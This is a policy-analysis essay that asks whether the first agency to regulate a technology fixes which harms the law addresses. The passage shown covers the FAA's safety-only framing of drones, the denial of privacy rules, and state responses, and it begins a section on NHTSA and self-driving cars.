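# How the first regulator of a technology shapes which harms are addressed: drones, self-driving cars, social media and frontier AI

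## The claim, and how it can be tested

Governments usually start regulating a new technology with the laws and agencies they already have. An agency decides that the technology falls under a statute it administers and applies that statute. The legislators who wrote it had particular dangers in mind, often those of a much older technology, and the agency focuses on the same dangers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, treated small drones as aircraft and declined to write privacy rules for them, on the ground that its statute makes it responsible for safety. The agency could take this position without believing that a camera hovering over a back garden was harmless.

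One claim about this pattern is that it lasts for years or decades. On this view, the first agency to take charge of a technology determines which of its harms the law deals with, and nobody else takes up the rest for a long time. The claim is important now for artificial intelligence, because legislators and companies have built early rules for the most capable models around the risk of catastrophe. If it is true, people with other complaints about AI should worry. Otherwise a narrow start matters little, because somebody else will deal with what it leaves out.

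### Terms

The *first regulator* of a technology is the first public body to assert authority over it with the power to impose binding requirements. This excludes institutes that only publish advice and companies that write rules for themselves. A regulator's *mandate* is the purposes and powers its statute gives it. Its *jurisdiction* is the range of things and conduct over which it may lawfully act. An agency may have jurisdiction over all drones in flight but no mandate to protect people's privacy from them.

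The *framing of harm* defines which effects of a technology count as the problem for regulators to solve. A *left-out harm* is one outside the first regulator's framing, whether or not anyone knew of it at the time.

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. It can make a narrow framing much more serious, because if a federal agency ignores a harm and federal law also stops the states from acting on it, the states can't serve as the backup they usually are. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) cites *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case in which the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices preempted injury claims under state law.

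### Why a first definition might last

Lewallen (2021), in *Emerging technologies and problem definition uncertainty*, points out that before a government can regulate, it has to define the problem and settle who may decide about it, and that a new technology can unsettle both. The article's case is cybersecurity in the United States, where new technologies multiplied the things an attacker could damage, and with them the number of government units that could claim jurisdiction. Unsure what kind of problem they faced, members of Congress relied heavily on agency officials as witnesses and concentrated on how to apply existing regulations. Lewallen argues that such scattered authority can produce piecemeal responses and a reliance on existing frameworks, which benefits the regulated industries. An old statute may therefore be applied at the start largely because it already exists. But when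 several agencies can claim a technology at once, which of them was first may be disputed.

Being first is an advantage if it brings what the sociologist Joseph Gusfield (1981), in *The Culture of Public Problems*, called *ownership* of a problem, the ability to shape how the public defines it. An owner influences both what people think causes a harm and whose job they think it is to address it, two questions that Gusfield kept separate. He studied drinking and driving. According to a later review of the book, *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research*, he found that researchers and policymakers traced car accidents to the moral failings of the individual motorist, the "killer drunk", when they could have looked at social institutions or physical surroundings. The same crash might be evidence of a badly lit road or the lack of a late bus. Gusfield thought this focus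 on the motorist was the result of political and ethical choices that objective conditions did not force on anyone. An agency that reaches a technology early is well placed to become an owner in this sense, but the drink-driving case is evidence only that framings are choices, not that whoever arrives first gets to make them.

Limited attention helps explain why outsiders accept the owner's definition. According to Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, a legislature can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time, so it leaves thousands of others to communities of specialists who work out of the public eye. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* calls such a community a *policy monopoly* when a single interest dominates it. A policy monopoly has an institution responsible for the subject and a supporting *policy image*, a mixture of factual information and emotive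 appeal. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes how insiders protect the monopoly by presenting the problem as largely solved, dull, or so technical that only experts can contribute. Framing the harm is a very effective way to keep outsiders out. Defining a technology's problem as collisions, for example, gives engineers a reason to take part but excludes civil-liberties lawyers.

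The theory also accounts for sudden change. People who lose in one *venue*, an institution that can make authoritative decisions, may look for another, such as a court or a state government. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, give the example of the tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and came mostly out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. Once a new image of an issue catches on, attention to the issue can attract more attention. Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime had all risen together. Institutions that reformers create during such a surge of attention tend to remain after it fades.

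We should therefore expect a long period of stability and then an abrupt change, which will often start outside the first regulator. But a theory that allows for both stability and upheaval can fit almost any history after the fact, and this one does not predict when upheavals will happen.

*Path dependence*, the tendency of early choices to make later departures from them harder, gives a more definite reason for the quiet. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues for this narrow sense of the term over the looser idea that history matters. He explains path dependence by *increasing returns*, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely. His illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red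 balls eventually settles at a level nobody could have predicted, and the early draws influence that level most. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from a half to two-thirds, while the hundredth changes either colour's share by less than one percentage point.

If the first draw is red, the long-run share of red, *x*, has the probability density 2*x* between 0 and 1, so red ends up in the majority with probability 1 − ¼ = ¾. The exact figure has no bearing on real agencies, but the general result is relevant to them. Even in a pure case of increasing returns, being first gives a large advantage but does not guarantee a majority.

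Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns, and they apply fairly well to a regulator. Set-up costs are high because the agency has had to hire engineers and write test procedures. Its staff learn by doing. Manufacturers, insurers and state legislatures coordinate their own arrangements with its rules, and everyone sends lobbyists where they expect others to send theirs. In politics, returns also increase because people who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their favour.

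The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that lock-in matters only when a better choice was feasible, and that markets make such cases rare because investors can profit from backing the better option. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution, and that an agency that performs badly seldom loses its customers to a rival. Its failures are hard to measure and harder to trace to a cause, and the politicians who might repair it think in the short term and must work through procedures that favour the status quo.

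This is a good answer, but his evidence comes mainly from political parties and voluntary associations. Of 40 very large American associations founded before 1900, fewer than half (19) kept their membership above roughly 1 per cent of the population for at least five decades, and none of the 40 was a regulator. Pierson's narrow definition also implies that the age of a framing proves nothing by itself. A definition of harm may survive for thirty years because it has become hard to change, or because few people wanted to change it.

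Kaminski attributes the problem to the regulator's tools. She argues that lawmakers who choose to treat the harms of AI as risks import *policy baggage* from other fields, by which she means the habits and blind spots of risk regulation. Formal analysis defines a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the measurable harm it would cause, so a harm that nobody can measure tends to be left out, however grave it is. She cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. On that account, the commission's method of analysis excluded the attacks, regardless of what the statute allowed.

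Risk regulation also generally assumes that people will use the technology, and tries to fix it. It often does nothing to compensate those it fails to protect, and it lets officials pass off policy choices as technical findings. Kaminski grants that it may still fit AI well enough in many ways. Her argument leads to a different prediction from Pierson's. If the tools of risk regulation exclude harms to dignity or autonomy, those harms will go unaddressed whichever agency comes first, as long as that agency thinks in terms of quantifiable risk.

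### How a definition gives way

Institutions can change a good deal without collapsing. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* distinguishes four ways they do so. Which one to expect depends on how easily defenders of the status quo can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rules.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example | Where to expect it |
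|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | New rules go in beside or on top of the old ones | A voucher option in a system of neighbourhood schools | Strong vetoes, little discretion |
| Drift | The old rule stays the same while conditions change, so its effect changes | Japan's ruling party left electoral districts alone as voters moved to the cities | Strong vetoes, much discretion |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Market institutions gradually overtake state control in China | Weak vetoes, little discretion |
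| Conversion | People put the old rule to a new use | The YMCA turns from a religious mission to community work | Weak vetoes, much discretion |

American federal politics has many veto points, so layering and drift seem the more likely ways for a federal definition of harm to change. In layering, a state may pass its own privacy law while the federal safety rule remains in place. In drift, the safety rule remains unchanged but covers less and less of what worries people.

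Conversion can also happen in unpromising conditions. Mahoney and Thelen retell Robert Lieberman's history of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and made extremely weak, more or less by design. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This history suggests that an agency's mandate doesn't settle which harms it will address. Officials who want to address a harm, and have allies in court, can sometimes achieve a lot with a weak statute.

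An institution's survival also does not show that its framing has survived. Mahoney and Thelen open with the British House of Lords, which began to take shape in the thirteenth century and still exists. Successive governments have cut its powers, added life peers and sharply reduced the number of hereditary ones. An agency may likewise regulate a technology for decades and quietly change its view of what is wrong with it.

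### Other explanations for the same pattern

Suppose an agency does not address a harm, and twenty years later the law still does little about it. The agency's framing may be the cause, but several other things could have led to the same result.

Congress may have chosen the framing. Baumgartner and Jones describe models of oversight in which legislators become more likely to rein in an agency the further it strays from what they want. In those models, an agency that declines to address a harm is following Congress's wishes, so the important decision was made by Congress. This explanation is strong where Congress considered the new technology and set the agency's limits itself, but much weaker where Congress wrote the statute decades earlier for other machines, because officials then had to decide for themselves what the statute's silence meant. Statutory text is also not always what holds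 an agency back. The legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman has argued that the limits on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are as much political and institutional as legal.

Some harms may go unaddressed because they are hard to regulate, whichever agency comes first. Fairness and dignity are difficult to measure, and people disagree about what the words mean. Other harms come from speech, where the First Amendment restrains every American regulator. Comparing jurisdictions can help test these explanations. If a state writes a workable rule on a harm that a federal agency had called unmanageable, difficulty was not the reason for the gap. The Constitution probably was the reason if courts strike down every attempt to regulate a harm, whichever regulator makes it.

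Many people would first explain the neglect of some harms by lobbying. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes the regulation of a new industry as a race. Officials learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching people use it. Meanwhile, the industry grows and gains the money, jobs and organisation that let it block new rules. By the time officials know which rule to write, they may have lost the power to impose it. If this is what happens, the neglected harms should be the ones that large firms would find most expensive to prevent, and the agency's mandate should matter little.

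Callander's chapter is a short theoretical sketch with little data, though it cites the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. The chapter also gives the agency some role. Firms look for a friendly agency among those with overlapping jurisdiction, so Callander suggests that legislators assign authority over AI clearly and in advance. Lobbying can therefore work through the choice of first regulator, and when it does, the two explanations are hard to distinguish.

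Perhaps existing law already covers the harms that a first regulator leaves out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of tort, contract and crime was ready for new technologies long before anyone proposed special statutes for them: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." On this view, an agency that declines to address a harm leaves it with the courts, where it belongs. Kaminski doubts this for the privacy harms of AI, which are often small and cumulative, involve no physical injury and are hard to trace to a cause. The Supreme Court has also made it harder to get standing to sue over privacy. Much of this disagreement can be tested by checking whether people with these complaints win cases under existing law. Dickinson wants fewer new rules, but also gives a reason why poor ones might last. Rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies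 hesitate to revise the rules they have written.

### The yardstick

Drones, self-driving cars, social media and frontier AI have little in common as machines. Five facts about each make them comparable:

1. The year in which a public body first claimed binding authority over the technology.
2. The harms inside that body's framing.
3. The harms that people raised and the body refused.
4. Who later took up each refused harm, if anyone did.
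5. How many years that took.

The wait for action on a left-out harm starts when the regulator asserts authority, which may be years before its first rule, or when somebody first raises the harm, if that is later. It ends when somebody takes up the harm, which means doing something binding about it through a statute, rule, enforcement action or judgment. Hearings and voluntary codes don't count. Where nobody has taken binding action, we know only that the wait is at least the time up to December 2026. For a technology as young as frontier AI, a short wait so far is therefore very weak evidence of anything. A refusal is an official act, such as denying a petition or stating that a matter lies beyond the agency's authority. A harm that nobody had yet raised cannot count as refused, although it may still be a left-out harm.

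The claim has a modest and a strong version. The modest version is that the first regulator keeps to its own framing. It fails if the agency takes up harms it had refused to address within, say, five years, under an unchanged mandate and without a court or Congress forcing it to. The strong version, which is the one that matters to the people harmed, is that nobody provides a remedy for harms outside that framing. It fails if states, courts or other agencies step in promptly, even if the first regulator never does. A single case could easily support the modest version and refute the strong one.

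Long waits alone would not establish either version of the claim. If regulators with quite different mandates take equally long to address the same kind of harm, the cause is probably something about the harm. If the wait ends when an industry loses its political strength, lobbying is the better explanation. The evidence for the claim would be most convincing if the first regulator declined to address a harm because it lacked authority, another body then handled it without great difficulty, and waits were longest where preemption or deference to the first regulator had kept other bodies from acting. Even that evidence would need some discounting, because people tend to write about technologies where a gap in the law was bad enough to notice, so the waits in well-known cases are probably longer than usual.

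## Drones: the FAA and the safety of the airspace

### How a drone became an aircraft

US law defines an aircraft as any device invented, used or designed to fly. The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't require a pilot on board, so it covers a toy quadcopter as well as an airliner. The FAA relied on this broad definition in 2007, when it issued a policy notice barring businesses from flying drones without its authorisation. This made the FAA the first regulator of civilian drones in the United States.

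Some operators resisted. In 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a foam glider with a camera around the University of Virginia to shoot promotional footage, and the FAA fined him $10,000 for flying recklessly. A judge threw out the fine in March 2014, remarking that under the agency's reading even a paper aeroplane might count as an aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, unanimously sided with the FAA that November. Congress had already endorsed the agency's view in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 (the Modernization Act), which defined an unmanned aircraft as an aircraft that nobody on board can control.

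Because drones were labelled aircraft, federal law immediately required them to have a registration and an airworthiness certificate, and their operators to have a pilot's certificate. The FAA conceded in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), its main drone rule, that these requirements suited small drones badly. A commercial pilot needed 250 hours of flying time, but this did not teach them what to do when the radio link to a drone failed. Drone operators could not comply with a 1968 regulation on watching for other aircraft, because it was written for pilots in a cockpit. Commercial operators therefore needed exemptions to fly legally, which the government issued by the thousand, and they had to deal with the FAA years before it had written a rule for them.

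In the Modernization Act, Congress asked for a plan to "safely accelerate" the entry of civilian drones into the national airspace, and for a final rule on small ones. Under Section 333, the Secretary of Transportation could let some drones fly before this work was complete, if they created no hazard to users of the airspace or to the public and posed no threat to national security. Congress listed the factors to weigh: size, weight, speed, operational capability, closeness to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator could see the drone. As a whole, the list concerns the risk of collision, although "operational capability" could be stretched to include a zoom lens.

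Congress also barred the FAA, under Section 336, from making rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew under certain conditions, until it repealed the section in 2018. A neighbour who flew a camera drone over the fence for fun often counted as a hobbyist. Even if the FAA had wanted to write privacy rules in 2016, it could not have applied them to many of the people homeowners complained about.

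### The two hazards behind the 2016 rule

In June 2016 the FAA published its small-drone rule, known as Part 107, which began by comparing the weights of drones and manned aircraft. A typical light aircraft weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds at take-off and a small drone weighs less than 55, so the drone will usually do much less damage if it crashes. But taking the pilot out of the aircraft created two hazards that manned flight does not have.

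One risk is collision, because a drone pilot standing in a field may not notice an approaching helicopter in time to avoid it. The other is what the FAA calls loss of positive control, when a fault, interference or distance breaks the link between the drone and its control station. Nobody can then steer the drone away from people, buildings or other aircraft.

Most of the rule's limits address one or both of these hazards. The operator or an observer must be able to see the drone with the naked eye, which helps them avoid other aircraft and keeps the drone fairly close. Drones must stay within 400 feet of the ground or of a structure, well below most manned traffic, and may not exceed 100 miles per hour. The 2016 version allowed flights only in daylight and twilight and prohibited them over people who were not taking part, though the FAA later relaxed both restrictions. Operators must pass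 a knowledge test and report any accident that causes serious injury or at least $500 of property damage.

Some of these limits protected privacy by accident. Having to keep a drone in sight, for example, makes it harder to follow a stranger's car across town. But the FAA can waive the line-of-sight limit, and most of the others, for an applicant who shows that the flight will be safe, without considering its effect on anyone's privacy.

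### Six years of asking for a privacy rule

The FAA knew about the privacy problem from the start. In April 2012, two months after the Modernization Act became law, Representatives Ed Markey and Joe Barton wrote to ask how the agency would protect people from surveillance. In September, the FAA replied that it would review privacy concerns in its rulemaking (Arrieta, Scott and Stanley, 2021, *Privacy Considerations for BVLOS Drones*).

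The same year, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, petitioned the FAA to establish privacy protections before commercial drones arrived. More than 100 organisations and experts joined the petition. By EPIC's account, the FAA denied it in 2014 because the privacy implications of drones "did not raise an immediate safety concern", but promised to consider the group's arguments in its work on small drones. When the agency proposed Part 107 in February 2015, it said privacy was beyond the rule's scope.

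EPIC sued, but the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because EPIC had challenged the denial of its petition too late and the proposed rule too early. EPIC also raised privacy in its comments on the proposed rule. The FAA counted about 180 comments on privacy among the more than 4,600 it received. Colorado's ski resorts and the state departments of agriculture wanted privacy provisions in the rule. Photographers argued that existing law was enough, and a group of news organisations preferred to leave the matter to the states. Even some commenters who worried about privacy, including the Colorado Cattlemen's Association, accepted that the issue was outside the FAA's authority.

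The final rule of June 2016 contained no privacy provisions, and the FAA gave four reasons. It had never regulated cameras and other sensors to protect individual privacy. Congress had not included an instruction to consider privacy in the Modernization Act's drone provisions. Reading an implied instruction into those provisions would greatly expand its authority "as a safety agency". And it had no power to make rules about privacy interests between third parties, such as a drone operator and a homeowner.

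EPIC sued again, arguing that the agency had read the word "hazard" too narrowly and that Congress had required it to deal with privacy. In June 2018 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration*, without ruling on either argument. The court held that EPIC lacked standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a court could remedy.

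EPIC offered little evidence of injury. Two members of its advisory board, one who lived in Florida and one who described drone tests around Boston, stated that they feared constant monitoring. Much of what they described was the testing of delivery drones, which Part 107 mostly did not authorise. Judge Sentelle wrote that, for the rest, the court would have to assume that the rule would bring more drones to Boston or Tampa, that these would carry cameras, that the cameras would record something, and that the recordings would invade the members' privacy seriously enough to count as a legal injury. EPIC also claimed an injury as an organisation but filed no affidavits to support the claim, although the court had reminded it to provide evidence.

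Better preparation might have helped EPIC's claim about its own work. Most challengers would still face the other difficulty, because the people most at risk from a permissive drone rule usually can't be identified until someone has filmed them. An agency that leaves out such a diffuse harm is therefore fairly safe from being sued over it. Kaminski's point about standing, which she made about AI, also applies to this decision about drones.

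### How much did the statute decide?

The FAA seems to have had a better argument than EPIC about what the Modernization Act required. Congress told the agency to determine whether drones could fly safely and gave it a list of mostly physical factors to consider. If the FAA had used that instruction to regulate photography, photographers would probably have sued.

The broader argument, that the FAA should deal only with safety because it is a safety agency, is weaker. The FAA has regulated aircraft noise since Congress told it to in 1968, and it must also consider the environmental effects of its rules. In 2016 one commenter complained about seeing drones in place of natural views. The FAA answered at some length, considering whether small drones would alter the visual character of an area or obstruct the scenery, and found no evidence that they would do so significantly. It therefore assessed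 the effect of drones on scenery, but made no rule about using them to look into people's gardens.

These examples partly support the FAA, because in both cases Congress had passed a law requiring it to look beyond safety. They suggest that the agency will consider a wider range of harms when Congress requires it to, but will not do so by interpreting its existing statutes more broadly, whereas officials at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did this with a weak statute.

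The FAA had some room to address privacy. EPIC argued in 2015 that privacy rules were necessary for safety, which is plausible because people shoot at drones. The FAA later reported that drone operators had described assaults and threats with firearms. Shooting down a drone causes the loss of control that Part 107 is meant to prevent. The agency could perhaps have used this to justify a modest rule against hovering low over occupied homes. It never tried such a rule, which might not have survived in court.

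It also mattered which agency the FAA passed a problem to. When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked for provisions to protect whales and seals, the FAA deferred to that agency, which has laws to enforce and recommends how far away aircraft should keep. For privacy, the FAA pointed to talks that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, was holding under a presidential memorandum. The talks could produce only voluntary best practices. The United States had no privacy agency with power over drone operators in general, so the FAA had no comparable agency to defer to.

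Congress had several chances to fill the gap. A version of the 2018 bill to renew the FAA's authority included privacy protections proposed by Senator Markey and Representative Peter Welch. According to EPIC, the version that passed required only a report on surveillance risks and set no baseline safeguards. By contrast, after a court struck down the FAA's registration scheme for hobby drones in May 2017, Congress restored it that December. By 2018 at the latest, Congress as well as the FAA had chosen the narrow framing, so the agency's reading of its old statute explains less of what followed.

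Industry may have influenced both. EPIC obtained documents from the FAA's Drone Advisory Committee, which companies dominated, and reported that its members had recognised the privacy risks and planned a privacy subcommittee. The committee then made its final recommendations without addressing privacy. EPIC was suing the committee at the time and was not a neutral observer, but the committee evidently considered privacy relevant if it planned a subcommittee on it.

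### Who took up privacy

Some states passed their own drone privacy laws without waiting for the FAA. In 2013, a year after EPIC's petition, Texas restricted photographing people or private property by drone for surveillance. Florida passed a similar law in 2015 and gave the people filmed a right to sue. That year California extended its invasion-of-privacy law to cover entering the airspace above another person's land to record private activity. By 2017 at least 38 states were considering drone bills.

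The FAA mostly left state and local governments room to act. In a fact sheet for them in December 2015, it listed privacy and trespass among the matters that federal regulation generally does not reach, and gave a ban on voyeurism by drone as an example of a law that would not need its approval. In Part 107, it declined to settle questions of preemption, saying that they depend on the facts of each case.

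Court outcomes have depended partly on how lawmakers wrote their rules. Newton, Massachusetts, whose stated aims included privacy, required drone owners to register with the city and banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal judge held that federal law preempted both provisions. Part 107 already required operators to stay below 400 feet, so Newton's ban left them almost nowhere to fly.

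Texas had more success defending its drone law, which limits surveillance photography and restricts flights over places such as prisons, stadiums and power plants. The National Press Photographers Association, another press group and a reporter challenged the law and won in the trial court on First Amendment grounds in 2022. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in 2023 in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*. It held that the surveillance provisions were a permissible way to protect privacy and that the no-fly provisions regulated flight, not speech. It also rejected the claim that federal law preempted the no-fly provisions, finding that federal law allows for state regulation of drones, particularly where privacy and critical infrastructure are concerned.

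Nobody in that case asked the court to hold that federal law preempted the surveillance provisions, so the remark about privacy was not necessary to the result, and the decision binds only the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Still, the case counts against the view that privacy was simply too hard to regulate. A state legislature wrote a rule on a subject the FAA had refused to regulate, and an appeals court upheld it against the most obvious constitutional objection. The rule did have faults. It had a long list of exemptions, many of them for businesses such as pipeline operators and estate agents, but journalists had none of their own.

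Legal protection of privacy from drones varied by state. In September 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that some states had passed privacy laws specifically for drones (B-330570). Others relied on older law about trespass, nuisance or voyeurism, which judges had developed for people on the ground. GAO also considered it unsettled how far up a landowner's rights extend and how they fit with federal control of the air just above the ground.

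Whether this is adequate protection is disputed. The News Media Coalition (2022) told the FAA that robust, technology-neutral state privacy laws already forbid the unlawful use of recording devices in private places. *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), also submitted to the FAA, argues that neither the states nor the federal government have privacy laws that could act as a backstop. About 20 states have consumer privacy laws, but these rely on notice and consent, and it is hard to see how a delivery drone's operator could get consent from everyone beneath it.

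Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the coalition's members want to film and the ACLU and EPIC want new rules. They may also be thinking of different harms. Old law deals reasonably well with a man who hovers a drone outside a bedroom window. It offers much less protection against the commercial uses that Arrieta and colleagues foresaw in 2021, such as estimating from lights and parked cars which houses are occupied, or recording who owns a grill or needs a new roof. Each picture shows something visible from the air and does little harm by itself, but the objection is to a company collecting such pictures of a whole town.

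Congress eventually gave the FTC a role in policing companies through section 375 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Under that section, a business that flies drones and violates its own privacy policy commits an unfair and deceptive practice, which the FTC can pursue under its existing authority over deception. Congress also said in the Act that commercial operators should have a written privacy policy, but did not require one. A company that makes no privacy promises therefore can't violate the section, and a careful lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible. The section does not cover hobbyists.

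People in Texas waited about a year after EPIC's 2012 petition for a binding law against drone surveillance, and people in Florida and California waited about three. In states without a drone law, people depended on what older laws covered. The first federal rule on commercial surveillance, section 375, took six years and covers only broken promises. More than fourteen years after the petition, there is still no general federal limit on what a drone operator may record. The strong version of the claim, that nobody steps in, is wrong about peeping neighbours in several large states but closer to the truth about companies.

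### Surveillance as a security problem

Security entered federal drone policy much more easily. The Modernization Act made a threat to national security a reason to keep a drone on the ground, and applicants for a drone pilot's certificate under Part 107 must pass a background check by the Transportation Security Administration. The 2018 Act in which Congress asked for a report on surveillance also gave the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security broad powers to detect and bring down drones they consider threatening.

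The most important security measure for ordinary operators is Remote ID, which works rather like a number plate. Under a rule the FAA published in January 2021, most drones must broadcast an identifying number by radio, along with their position, height and speed and the location of the control station or take-off point. A bystander with a suitable phone app can pick up the signal, but only the FAA and authorised officials can match the number to a name. The FAA adopted the rule so that it, the police and security agencies could identify drone operators and find those flying dangerously.

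EPIC had asked for something similar in 2015, for reasons of privacy. It wanted people to be able to identify whoever was watching them, and it also wanted each drone to broadcast its purpose and surveillance capabilities. When the FAA proposed Remote ID at the end of 2019, EPIC welcomed the proposal as following its own recommendations. The final rule gave EPIC part of what it had sought. A woman who notices a drone above her garden may be able to learn from the broadcast where the pilot is, but not whether the drone is filming, or for whom. People who want a regulator to address a harm it has left out can evidently make some progress, but only on the parts of their remedy that also serve a purpose the regulator recognises.

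The federal government took up surveillance by drones when it suspected a foreign power of doing the watching. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, a register of communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. New models on the list can't get the FCC authorisation they need to be sold in the United States, although the original listing let people keep using drones they already owned. Congress had started the process a year earlier with a defence act that called for a security review of the Chinese makers DJI and Autel. The officials who found that the drones posed a security risk cited unauthorised surveillance and the transfer of sensitive data abroad among their reasons.

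The government acted against Chinese drones but not American ones, even though a camera on either can take the same picture of the same back garden.

Nobody published an estimate of the expected harm from foreign makers collecting footage from American drones. If regulators left out neighbours and companies because privacy harms are hard to measure, they should have left out foreign makers too. Kaminski's account of risk regulation fits this episode poorly, perhaps because national security officials have never had to quantify their fears as safety engineers do.

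Agencies' mandates better explain why regulators acted on security but not on neighbours' privacy. A statute required the FCC to keep a list of dangerous equipment and to act on the findings of security agencies, but no agency had a comparable statute on neighbours' privacy. The security remedy was also simpler, because the FCC could refuse to authorise a product. A privacy rule would have to distinguish a roof inspection from snooping and a news photographer from a stalker, and each distinction would raise questions about free speech.

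But Congress had written this mandate with Chinese equipment makers in mind, and the politics were also much easier than those of a general privacy rule. American drone makers stood to gain from the exclusion of their largest foreign competitor, while a privacy rule would impose costs on them and their customers. Callander's lobbying account would therefore predict the same result as an account based on mandates, and the drone case can't distinguish between them. It does show that federal regulators were able to treat a drone's camera as a source of harm once somebody had described the harm as a matter of national security. Their solution put no new limits on what an American company can film with an American drone.

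### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 requires most drones to stay within their operators' sight, which makes long delivery routes and pipeline inspections impractical without a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, to make flights beyond visual line of sight routine. They would cover flights up to 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load, 24 times the Part 107 weight limit (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

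Under the proposal, smaller and simpler operations would need a permit and larger ones a certificate. Many operators would have to use private companies, which the FAA calls automated data service providers, to keep drones apart. The FAA's summary, *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025), lists operations, manufacturing, separation from other aircraft, authorisation, security, and reporting and record keeping among the subjects covered. These are the concerns of 2016 on a larger scale, with more attention to security. The list does not include the privacy of people on the ground.

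The proposal did come with a privacy document. The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) applies principles for the fair handling of information to the names, addresses and telephone numbers that manufacturers, operators and service providers would submit through a new online system. It finds that the FAA would collect the minimum necessary. It considers only the data of the agency's applicants because the law that requires such assessments concerns information that the government itself collects, and the FAA had done the same for Part 107. The result is still odd for people living under a delivery route, because the assessment does not cover the drones' cameras.

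The ACLU and EPIC asked the FAA to apply the same tool to drone operators. Before receiving a permit, a company or government body would publish its own assessment, stating the purpose of its flights, the power of its zoom lens, what it would record, and who would see the results. Anyone could use a free phone app to look up a passing drone and read about it. Operators would collect only the data their task required. For example, a drone inspecting a railway might electronically block out the gardens beside the track. The two groups asked the FAA to require or encourage such limits "to the extent of its authorities" and to urge Congress to enact them.

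Their filing, which EPIC also published as *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), goes further and asks the FAA to let communities restrict drones or ban them entirely, seeking permission from Congress if it needs to. The groups argue that a uniform national rule makes sense for airliners, which could not operate if every county set its own terms, but that a low-flying drone is more like an electric scooter. They say a resident annoyed by road traffic can ask the council for speed bumps, while one annoyed by drones would have to call the federal government.

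Under this approach, a delivery network that crosses a dozen towns would face a dozen sets of rules, and some towns would probably use their powers to keep drones out for reasons unrelated to privacy. But the groups are right about where the FAA's narrow view could do the most damage. So far the states have been able to act because the FAA left them room. If a right to fly under Part 108 overrode their laws as well, the agency, which has declined to protect privacy itself, would also be preventing others from doing so.

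The rule has been delayed repeatedly. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, but the FAA published it eleven months late. A presidential order of June 2025 called for a final rule within 240 days, by February 2026. In January 2026 the FAA instead reopened the proposal for comment on how drones and manned aircraft should make themselves electronically visible to each other and which should give way. Both subjects concern one of the two hazards in Part 107, the risk that a drone will fail to see and avoid another aircraft.

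The FAA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the rule's contents were not yet public. The law gives the agency until 7 December to issue it. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still under way on 3 December. Unless the final text contains something new on privacy, the position the FAA took when it denied EPIC's petition in 2014 will have lasted more than twelve years.

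## Self-driving cars: NHTSA and the crashworthy vehicle

### From careless drivers to unsafe cars

Self-driving cars came under a law that Congress had written to correct an earlier view of what made driving dangerous. Until the mid-1960s, American officials mostly blamed road deaths on bad drivers, and relied on driver education, traffic police and better roads to reduce them. Critics, including the lawyer Ralph Nader in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), replied that drivers would always make mistakes and that manufacturers could build cars in which people survived them. Many injuries happen in what engineers call the second collision, when the occupant hits the steering column or the dashboard, and a padded dashboard protects careless drivers as well as careful ones.

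Congress took the critics' side in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Vehicle Safety Act), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation (DOT), administers today. The Act defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury when an accident happens. The federal framing of harm therefore changed at least once in this field, though it took a statute, a new agency and a great deal of public anger. The older framing also survived. A companion law of 1966 paid the states to run programmes on drivers and roads, and Gusfield was still writing about the "killer drunk" fifteen years later.

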